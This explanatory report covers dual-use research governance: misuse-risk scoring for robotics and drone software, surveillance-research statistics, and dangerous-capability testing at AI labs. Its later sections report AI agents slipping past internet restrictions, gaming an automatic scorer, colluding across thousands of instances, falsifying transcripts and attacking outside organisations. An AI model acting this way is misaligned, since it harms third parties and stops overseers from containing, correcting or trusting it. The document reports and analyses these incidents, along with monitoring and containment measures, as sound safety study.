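Rohde reports that university officials admit they will most likely not know what Los Alamos does in its part of the centre. The university had more oversight in the Cold War, when officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts of its Willow Run Laboratories, an off-campus site for mostly classified military research. It could again appoint a committee of officials with clearances. Without one, nobody on the academic side could check what some 90 per cent of the machine is used for.

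Dingell (2026) complained in June of a continuing lack of transparency. Residents also object to the noise, the emissions from backup generators and the risk to the Huron River beside the site. The university replies that the centre will not draw water from the river or discharge into it, that the generators will burn fuel made from vegetable oil, and that the noise 800 to 900 feet away will be like a quiet indoor conversation. Its environmental studies are due to run until March 2027, so the regents voted before they could see the full results.

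The university also says the centre will use less than a tenth of the energy of commercial data centres. That is true compared with the 1.4-gigawatt project proposed for Saline Township, but many commercial data centres are smaller than 100 megawatts.

Paul Brown, the regent who voted against the project, wanted a site where the community would consent. The plan may still change, since the township's lawyer has promised to fight it in court and Michigan's governor-elect supports a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

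### Does military research displace civilian research?

Money, computing time and researchers that go to military work are not available for anything else. This loss is harder to measure than electricity use, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Rohde's best historical evidence comes from physics. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, supplied 96 per cent of federal money for the physical sciences on US campuses. By the mid-1960s three-quarters of new physics PhDs specialised in nuclear or solid-state physics, the fields these agencies funded most generously. Some physicists dismissed cosmology and quantum theory as not "real physics".

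These figures make it likely that military money changed what physicists studied. They don't show that it reduced the amount of civilian physics, since Congress might have spent much less on physics without a military reason. Solid-state physics also led to civilian electronics, so physicists in military-funded fields may still have contributed to civilian research.

Current budgets are a more direct sign of displacement. The White House's request for fiscal 2027 would raise funding for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, by 12 per cent while cutting the Department of Energy's clean energy and other civilian research. But Congress decides the final amounts, and the administration might have wanted the civilian cuts anyway.

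It is unclear whether the Michigan project will displace civilian work. Grasso argued that the university's present computing is too small for modern research, and a tenth of a very large machine may be more than its scientists would otherwise get. But the university could have spent its $220 million on a smaller machine for civilian work alone. It could help settle the question by publishing each year how many chip-hours its civilian projects request and receive.

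## Assessing how a project could be misused

A misuse assessment examines how somebody could use a project's results in ways its makers would not want. Robotics has little guidance of its own on this, so Righetti and Boulanin borrow a procedure from general risk management. A laboratory identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each misuse would be, and decides whether to accept, avoid, reduce or transfer the risk.

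The first step, identifying possible misuses, is often the easiest. Righetti and Boulanin name four broad kinds of misuse of robotics: military operations, terrorist attacks, crime, and surveillance. They think anyone could foresee that camera-based navigation software might be used for drone surveillance and drone strikes. Misuse of abstract work is harder to foresee, because a theorem about route planning may have dozens of applications that nobody has thought of yet.

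A misuse assessment that lists only people who might copy the work can miss those who would attack it. Hackers could take over robots that civilians already use, or insert a flaw into the shared code. In 2024, two open-source foundations warned that unknown people had tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program distributed with the Linux operating system. Most users of ROS, the open robotics software, say they spend too little on security.

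The laboratory judges severity by who or what the misuse would harm, whether the harm would be a single local event or repeated and widespread, and whether it would result directly from the misuse or through later effects.

The last step is to decide whether to accept, avoid, reduce or transfer the risk. Accepting it means releasing the work without special measures, and avoiding it may mean pausing the project or not publishing. Reducing it means making misuse harder or limiting the damage, for example by restricting what the laboratory releases. Righetti and Boulanin use "transfer" for warning colleagues or alerting a government. The word is a little misleading, because a ministry that receives a warning doesn't have to cover the loss as an insurer would. It may do nothing, or may decide it wants the software for itself. A laboratory should treat the risk as unchanged until somebody acts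 on the warning.

### What makes misuse more likely

Righetti and Boulanin say the likelihood of misuse depends on how mature the work is, how its makers share it, and how much skill someone would need to reuse it. The form in which work is shared can matter as much as its content. Source code in a public repository is easy to change. A compiled library that exposes only a few functions is harder to adapt, and someone working from a paywalled paper has to write the program themselves.

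They illustrate this by comparing an open-source surgical robot with drone flight software. Both could be used to hurt people, but they rate the flight software as riskier because it is more likely to be misused directly and because a mobile machine can do harm on a larger scale. A surgical robot can injure only someone within reach of its arms, and whoever downloads the design still has to build it, whereas flight software runs on cheap drones already on sale.

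The cost of a drone and the skill needed to fly it are separate barriers to misuse, but they are easy to confuse. In CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, the journalist David Hambling compares the drones that have mattered most in Ukraine. The kind of camera drone that photographers use costs up to $2,500, and almost anyone can fly it. A racing drone typically costs less than $500 to assemble but needs a much better pilot. Long-range attack drones cost perhaps $35,000 each and are harder still to acquire, though Hambling thinks a well-supported extremist group could get them.

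Hambling expects autonomy to make lack of skill less of a barrier, since one person could in principle send out dozens of drones without being able to fly any of them. Research that replaces a pilot's skill with software may therefore raise the likelihood of misuse more than research that makes drones cheaper.

Misuse also requires someone who wants to do it. Hambling cites a 2019 case in the United States where a man used a consumer drone to drop home-made bombs on his former girlfriend's house, and is surprised that such attacks have not been more common. They may be becoming more common. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, reports that lone attackers and small cells increasingly try to use commercial drones, helped by the ease of buying them, 3D printers and instruction manuals from terrorist groups.

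Armed groups differ widely in what they can do. ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East* finds that Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis, Islamic State and the Kurdistan Workers' Party differ from other violent groups in having kept up drone programmes over a long period and shown that they can innovate. An assessment should therefore identify a plausible user and what that user still lacks, because "terrorists could use this" is too vague to score.

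### How open robotics software reached armies and armed groups

Military reuse of open robotics software is common enough to plan for, as shown by ROS and the drone firmware Betaflight, which both began as civilian projects. ROS reached a combat vehicle in only a few steps. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes ROS-M, the military version, as an ecosystem in which approved government and industry developers share packages for military robots. The Army then built its Robotic Technology Kernel, a common software system for ground robots, on ROS-M. That kernel runs on the RCV-L, an unmanned combat vehicle, according to Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II of Modular Autonomy and Robotic Software*.

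University students use the same kernel. The U.S. Army's *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* describes a contest at Oakland University where student teams' vehicles had to stay between chalk lines and steer around obstacles. The Army says these tasks resemble the duties of unmanned ground systems in the field.

Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, pledged in a statement on Robohub not to weaponise mobile robots or support others who do. But the pledge covers only Open Robotics' own conduct, and the Army did not need its help because the code was public.

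In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks near several Russian air bases, in an attack called Operation Spider's Web. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with drone hobbyists. It also reports that the attack destroyed a third of Russia's long-range bombers, though accounts of the damage differ. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, said it had started in his basement 18 years earlier.

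It is hard to say how much the attack depended on ArduPilot. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the drones relied on it for navigation. Hambling writes that pilots flew them over the Russian mobile-phone network, with AI targeting as a backup. Both accounts could be true, in which case the autopilot was one part of an operation that Ukraine said had taken more than a year to prepare. Righetti and Boulanin themselves call the falling price of commercial drones the main reason Ukrainians could adapt so many.

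Their list of likelihood factors leaves out what the user would have done without the project. In this case, Ukraine might have adapted another autopilot or written its own if ArduPilot had not existed. A new program that duplicates free software adds little risk, even if it is polished and easy to use. A rough prototype may add much more if it supplies the one piece an armed group has been unable to build.

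Small drones show how quickly an estimate of severity can go out of date. Islamic State began using them in Iraq in 2014, and Righetti and Boulanin say it has exploited open-source tools such as QGround, a program for controlling drones from the ground. Hambling writes that these early drones caused alarm and delays but little serious damage, partly because American forces jammed them. Hambling also cites an estimate from the defence think tank RUSI that by 2025 small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems in Ukraine. A committee that rated hobby-drone software as low-severity in 2015 would have had good evidence at the time, but would have needed to review that rating as drone use changed.

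Whether any of this counts as misuse is a separate question. Amanda Brock, head of the open-source association OpenUK, points out in OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) that Russia would have used the destroyed aircraft to kill Ukrainians. The same release can also help opposing sides. The American and Chinese militaries, for example, reportedly both use Meta's Llama language models. A committee that tries to settle which armies deserve the technology may never reach the assessment, so it can score the harm first and then argue about whether anything justifies it.

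### Scoring one project

Righetti and Boulanin offer a simple matrix for comparing risks, in which the assessor rates likelihood and severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them. The camera-guided drone from the table of technology readiness levels is a good test case. At level 4, it flies an indoor course without satellite navigation, and the team must decide whether to publish documented code with its paper.

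Likelihood and severity scores mean little without definitions. In the illustrative scores below, likelihood is 1 if the named user would need years of further work, 2 if months and 3 if weeks. Severity is 1 for loss of property, 2 for injuries to a few people and 3 for deaths.

| Misuse | Severity | Likelihood and score, paper alone | Likelihood and score, paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army fits the system to attack drones so that they can fly through jamming | 3 | 2, so 6 | 3, so 9 |
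| An armed group attacks a site that relies on jamming for protection | 3 | 1, so 3 | 2, so 6 |
| Thieves survey the inside of a warehouse | 1 | 1, so 1 | 2, so 2 |

Publishing the code raises every score. The army gains least, because it employs engineers who could write the program from the paper. The armed group gains more, because the code saves it years of work and because jamming is the defence that worked against Islamic State's early drones.

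The next step is to turn the scores into a decision, and here the printed scheme is inconsistent. The labels inside the matrix disagree with the bands in its caption:

| Score | Boxes in the matrix with this score | Label in the matrix | Band in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Low | Low |
| 2 | 2 | Low | Low |
| 3 | 2 | Medium | Low |
| 4 | 1 | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | 2 | High | Medium and high |
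| 9 | 1 | High | High |

This is probably a slip, but it affects four of the nine boxes, including the two that matter most for publishing the paper alone. On the lenient reading, the armed-group risk of 3 is low and may need no action, while the army risk of 6 is medium and needs some measures to reduce it. On the strict reading, the armed-group risk is medium and the army risk is high, so the team must drastically reduce the army risk or avoid it. A team keen to publish could, in good faith, choose the lenient reading after seeing its scores.

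A laboratory should set the thresholds before scoring any project, so that nobody can change them to get the result they want. It could follow the labels in the matrix, with 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 6 and 9 as high. It should write the thresholds and the definitions of each level on the form, and use the same form for every project.

Even with fixed thresholds, the method has faults. A final score of 3 can mean an unlikely massacre or a frequent theft, and few people would treat those alike. Multiplying the scores also makes a death count as exactly three times as bad as a broken window. The simplest safeguard is to discuss any misuse with a severity of 3, whatever its final score.

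The matrix does not include benefits either, though Righetti and Boulanin say a laboratory must weigh them. The same drone could search a collapsed mine for survivors, and other researchers could check the results more easily if they had the code. The assessors should record these benefits next to the scores rather than quietly lower a risk rating because they like the project.

Two people can also disagree about a rating without either making a mistake. A company that hopes to sell a camera system may see less risk in it than the people being filmed do. Righetti and Boulanin recommend involving people with different views and publishing the reasoning. It would help if the assessors first wrote down their scores separately, since the rest of a laboratory can easily adopt the professor's estimate if the professor speaks first.

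### Two counts of surveillance research

A reviewer who cannot predict what will happen to one paper can look at what happened to similar ones. Two large studies have examined computer vision's links with surveillance, and their headline figures differ widely.

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), the preprint of the 2025 *Nature* study of patents, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues linked more than 19,000 papers from the CVPR conference to over 23,000 patents that cite them. They also read 100 papers and 100 of the citing patents line by line, and found that 90 per cent of these papers and 86 per cent of these patents extracted data about humans.

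"Data about humans" is a broad category. In the papers, 35 per cent extracted data about body parts, mostly faces, and 36 per cent about whole bodies. Another 18 per cent concerned spaces that people use, such as homes, offices and roads. One of these papers was about dividing a scene into objects and used a picture of an office as its example. If data about such spaces is not counted, the share of papers that extracted data about humans falls to 72 per cent.

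The sampling matters more, because all 100 papers already had a patent citing them. The 90 per cent therefore does not describe computer vision as a whole. Springer Nature's press release gives the figures accurately, but Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* carries it under a headline saying that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people". The study doesn't show that, because a system can extract data about people for other reasons, such as making a car brake for pedestrians.

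For *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham used software to search the titles and abstracts of about 260,000 English-language papers from across the field, published from 2015 to 2019. Roughly 14,000, or 5.5 per cent, mentioned at least one of six tasks: recognising faces, actions or emotions, following a person from one camera to another, counting people in crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition.

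| | Kalluri and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers behind the headline figure | 100 from one conference, all with a citing patent | About 260,000 from across the field |
| Method | People read the full text and figures | Software searched titles and abstracts |
| What counts | Any data about people or the spaces they use | Six named surveillance tasks |
| Result | 90% | 5.5% |

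A paper on face recognition could count in both studies, but a paper on detecting everyday objects, with "person" as one of its categories, would count only in the first. Acharya and colleagues deliberately excluded such general-purpose tasks, which appeared in about half of the 2019 papers they examined. They describe their count as conservative, though it would have stayed below 7 per cent even if they had added vaguer terms such as "video surveillance".

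General-purpose work also deserves attention. The most-cited 2019 paper on following people between cameras tested its method on shoppers in a supermarket, and its results suggested that most of the recent progress had come from better ways to train any neural network. The researchers who developed those training methods may never have thought about surveillance.

The 5.5 per cent is not a strict minimum, though, because some papers on face recognition serve purposes other than surveillance, such as sorting family photographs. Neither study estimates how likely a new project is to end up in a surveillance system. The Georgetown figure better indicates how often researchers openly work on such tasks, while the larger figure shows how often work that inventors have already found useful involves people.

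The rise over time also needs careful interpretation. Among papers cited by patents, Kalluri and colleagues found that the share linked to surveillance patents grew from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s. They classed a patent as surveillance if it contained at least one word from a list of terms for people, their bodies or the places they use. They checked each word against ten patents, but the test still does not distinguish security cameras from safety features.

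Much of the fivefold increase in surveillance-linked papers came from growth in the number of papers cited by patents, which rose from 664 in the 1990s to 2,327 in the 2010s, counting eight years of each decade. If the surveillance share had stayed at 50 per cent, the number of linked papers would still have grown three and a half times.

The study's close reading of papers is its most useful part for someone reviewing a single project. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned people in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting". Another did not mention people in its text or figures, but its test data showed them walking along a pavement. A search of titles and abstracts would miss both. A reviewer should therefore open the dataset and read the labels before accepting that a project has nothing to do with people.

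### Mine detection with NATO money

A military funder's name can mislead the assessment. Garcia and Katirai describe two landmine-detection projects supported by NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme. One is the work with drones and trained honeybees. The other uses microwave holography, which builds an image of a buried object from reflected microwaves. Real examples are scarce, so its researchers made a synthetic dataset to train software that recognises mines.

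The programme's stated purpose is to support civil security activities that also "respond to NATO’s strategic objectives". That wording covers clearing mines both to return fields to farmers and to let troops cross them. Landmines block farmland and cut communities off from one another, and nearly half of the civilians they killed or injured in 2024 were children.

Garcia and Katirai warn that an army could reuse mine-detection systems in an attack, but this is more plausible for the microwave scanner than for the bees. Soldiers under fire are unlikely to wait for bees to gather over a minefield. The scanner might one day be mounted on a military vehicle, so it deserves a higher likelihood score, although the project is still making synthetic training images and has a long way to go. Both projects have the same funder, so the difference in their scores comes only from the technical details.

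The reviewer should also compare each risk with the harm of doing nothing. If a laboratory abandoned the scanner to keep it from armies, the mines would stay in the ground, and a well-funded army could still develop its own scanner. Garcia and Katirai recommend starting from the needs of the affected communities. Mine-clearance workers could tell the laboratory whether the method would help them, and how slow or fragile it could be and still be useful. If the project still requires speeds that no clearance team needs, that gives the committee a better reason for concern than the funder's identity does.

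### How well researchers foresee misuse

The procedure relies on the researchers' own forecasts, and there is little evidence on how accurate these are. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that researchers are well placed to anticipate the effects of their work because they understand it best. That is reasonable, but researchers who understand an algorithm well may know nothing about smuggling, policing or war.

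In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS tried such forecasts on a large scale by asking authors to describe the broader impact of their papers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined these statements. Some authors discussed both benefits and harms. Others left out harms or denied that there were any, and one wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Some discussed only how their work would affect other researchers.

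These statements show that authors can fill in a form without much thought. The study covered only what they wrote in 2020, not what happened afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether their forecasts were right. An author who predicted no harm may have been careless, or may have been correct that an obscure theorem would cause none.

ArduPilot offers a better test because its developers put their concern in writing years before the attack on Russia's air bases. In a code of conduct dated January 2018, they pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate weaponisation, and to try to find out the intent behind work that might lead to a weapon (ArduPilot, 2018). A user later raised the same worry in the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, and described seeing images of military drones, especially in the Middle East, that used ArduPilot-related products.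 Someone replied that this was regrettable and pointed to the code of conduct.

So the developers foresaw the kind of misuse seven years early, but not the event itself. According to OpenUK, Jason Short, another of ArduPilot's creators, said after the attack that he would never have predicted the outcome in a million years. This difference matters for an assessment form because in 2018 it was realistic to forecast that somebody might put the autopilot on a weapon, but anyone asked which air base and which year could only have guessed.

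The ROS community had a similar warning. Five years before posting *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization* on its forum, the writer had given a talk about civilian drones on the battlefield. The writer complained that many people in the drone business liked to ignore the dual-use nature of their work. But warnings that came true are easier to find because people bring them up again, so a funder cannot use these cases to estimate how often such predictions are right.

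An author can report that a program detects people without imagining a police force using it. Kalluri and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that authors fully anticipated the surveillance uses their study found, on the grounds that it counted only what papers and patents reported. The study also found papers that never mentioned data about people but led to patents for monitoring people, which suggests that some authors missed the use or chose not to mention it.

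A funder could test its applicants' foresight at little cost. It could ask them how likely a defined event is by a set date, rather than whether misuse is possible. An applicant might, for example, give a 20 per cent chance that an arms company will publicly advertise a product using the project's code within five years. One forecast would not show how good applicants' foresight is, but after a few hundred the funder could check whether events rated at 20 per cent happened about a fifth of the time. It could also ask an outsider with military or police experience to forecast the same events, and compare their accuracy with the applicants'.

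Someone would also have to record the outcomes. Righetti and Boulanin propose that a professional body, such as a committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, track real cases of dual use and misuse, noting the technology, place and application. Armies and criminals hide much of what they do, so the register would miss cases and make cautious forecasters look too pessimistic. Even an incomplete register would give the next committee some frequencies to start from when it chooses between a 1 and a 3.

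## Testing for dangerous capabilities inside the laboratory

A misuse assessment relies on judgement about what somebody could do with a project, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. Running this evaluation just before release may be too late, because the model could already have caused harm during training, testing or use by the developer's staff.

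OpenAI had this problem in 2026 with a model built to work alone for long periods, which employees were already using in a limited trial. This was an internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model before, or without, public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. So the model spent an hour finding a way past its internet restrictions and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but competitors had already seen the technique, and six later record entries cite it.

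That leak did little harm, but it was irreversible. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the problem, probably because earlier models stopped when they reached such a barrier. The company paused staff access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that can halt a session. It then restored limited access.

Unreleased models carry other risks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that staff often work with versions that lack the safeguards in the public ones, and that a dishonest employee or a hacker could exploit these versions. Models also write much of the code behind their successors, so a faulty model could affect the next one.

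These failures have occurred at more than one company. In a May 2026 report, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed models and information to the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 44 incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

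### How an evaluation works

A laboratory that wants to know whether its model would help amateurs break into computer networks first has to define the harm precisely. For example, it could test whether someone without training could take control of a small company's network within a week with the model's help, whereas "misuse in hacking" is too vague to test.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people can already do, and either immediate or impossible to repair. By these five criteria, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Nuclear and radiological risks are still on a separate research list. A harm can be left off the main list because nobody knows how to measure it yet, so its absence doesn't mean it is unlikely.

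The team then needs tasks that stand in for the harm, since it cannot attack a real company. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The exercise should require the same skills as the real attack. Somebody should also check that each task has a solution, because failing an impossible task is not evidence about the model's abilities.

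The laboratory should next set a threshold for what counts as dangerous, before anyone sees a result. It might choose, for example, breaking into 5 of 20 practice networks. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to make its thresholds measurable. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument afterwards, but it ties the decision to one set of tasks, which may soon be too easy.

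The testers must also try hard to bring the ability out, a process called elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this among the commitments that companies' policies share. Elicitation means switching off safeguards, supplying good tools and instructions, and allowing many attempts. A model's failure after one careless prompt is weak evidence of safety, because a criminal might keep trying for weeks.

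A high score may still matter little if people can do the same thing without the model. To find out, the laboratory could recruit 80 amateurs and give half of them, chosen at random, access to the model. If 10 of the 40 without it and 18 of the 40 with it break into the practice network, the model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 40 points, so the model might give no help or a great deal. Halving that interval would take about four times as many volunteers.

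Finally, the laboratory has to decide in advance how it will respond to each test result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. This rule affected development in August 2026, when OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls.

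The rule is less firm than it looks because OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

### What a clean result can prove

One convincing success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Laboratories need far more runs to show that a dangerous outcome is rare, and they can easily underestimate how many.

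If the true chance of a dangerous outcome in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with seeing none at 95 per cent confidence, which is very close to 3 divided by *n* when *p* is small. After 300 runs without a dangerous outcome, the true rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent. A laboratory needs about 3,000 such runs to support a limit of 0.1 per cent.

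| Runs, all without a dangerous outcome | Highest true rate they allow | Dangerous outcomes in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

These figures assume that no run produces a dangerous outcome. A single dangerous outcome raises the number of runs needed for the 0.1 per cent limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A small test can also miss a danger by chance. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a team that stops at 300 runs has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous outcomes.

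The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every dangerous outcome. If they catch only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2 per cent even after 300 apparently clean runs. The runs must also be independent, which they are not if one agent can pass what it learns to the next.

Even a flawless calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. A criminal looks for requests that work rather than choosing them at random from the laboratory's list. Real tasks may also last much longer than the test. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, which a short test would miss.

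Anthropic had a similar experience with its Claude Mythos Preview model. It introduced a 24-hour review before letting agents based on the model work more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored use. The institute concludes that control should depend mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring. That is sensible, provided the first stage gives the model little opportunity to do damage.

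### When the tests themselves did harm

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

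Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Better task design might have removed much of the incentive to cheat, but it would not have fixed their readiness to attack an outside company.

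Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The broad account is well supported by the messages themselves, but the exact counts are less certain. (The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which would belong in an inventory of in-kind support.)

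Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

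AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so no agent needed to escape. It had no real-time monitoring of the exercise itself. Its general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

A test this small can establish little about a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 attempts, or 21 per cent. The other came from GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 attempts. The remaining five models had none, but they made only 44 attempts between them. If each made about nine, its true rate could still be as high as 28 per cent, so AISI's figures cannot show that those models are safer than Mythos 5. The runs were also not all independent, because one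 agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for AISI to examine whether the model thought the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that they were, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Their recreations were simulations too, so the attack rates may not match those in real use. Still, an evaluator should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a test.

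Anthropic found four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. The company did not find that incident, which happened in January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

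All these cases involve a conflict between measuring the most a model can do and containing it. Testers have to remove safeguards to measure this, but a model without safeguards needs the strongest containment. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks have an intended solution. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, which a laboratory can often install in advance. But cutting off the internet is not enough by itself, because the OpenAI agents found one another through a shared internal service.

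### What OpenAI and Anthropic do before wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review checks whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it is not yet sure how the model will behave. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. Employees can later connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so good behaviour and monitoring become more important.

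The stages address one of the Future of Life Institute's July criticisms, that OpenAI should assess the risks of internal deployment before wide staff use. However, OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so it is unclear how many the group reviews.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A safety case for training might claim that the model cannot reach the internet. To support this claim, the laboratory would need evidence that every machine blocks outside traffic, that nobody has changed the settings since the last check, and that staff could stop the model if these protections failed.

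On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The company can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Eight days after the breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Reviewers should therefore ask to see the evidence behind anything called a safety case.

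Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced this and other voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes rules to slow the process by which AI systems build their own successors. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

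The wait gives staff time to find faults before a model can pass them on. It is much longer than the 24-hour review, but it may still be too short to reveal behaviour that appears only in very long tasks, because a week-long task can run only twice in a row in that time.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts as such work. The criticism is fair because an experiment that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they could compare the computing logs with the date training ended.

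### Robots and university laboratories

University laboratories rarely run dangerous-capability evaluations, but they can run small ones. For the camera-guided drone, the harm might be that someone with no flying experience steers it to a chosen spot while a jammer blocks satellite signals. The laboratory could ask one group of novices to fly an indoor course with the project's code and another to fly it with existing free autopilot software. If both groups do equally well, publishing the code adds little to this risk.

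Elicitation matters here too, because an outsider may have a better camera or more time to tune the software than the doctoral student who wrote it. The laboratory should test the best version that a competent engineer could assemble in a few weeks.

Rare failures are much harder to measure on robots. At five minutes each, 3,000 flights would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, not counting time to charge batteries and repair crash damage. By working together, the seven universities behind RoboArena ran 4,284 trials, or about 612 for each robot policy if spread evenly. If a policy completed 612 trials without a failure, that would support an upper limit of about 0.5 per cent on its failure rate. The same network could also test for dangerous abilities.

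A simulator can run thousands of flights overnight, but it may leave out the gust of wind or the reflection that causes a real crash. It is therefore more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. The laboratory can then use its limited flying time to test the situations that went worst in simulation.

A robot is in some ways simpler to contain than a software agent, because a net or a locked door can hold it. But it needs to be stopped faster, because a drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 350 metres in the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for halting a research job.

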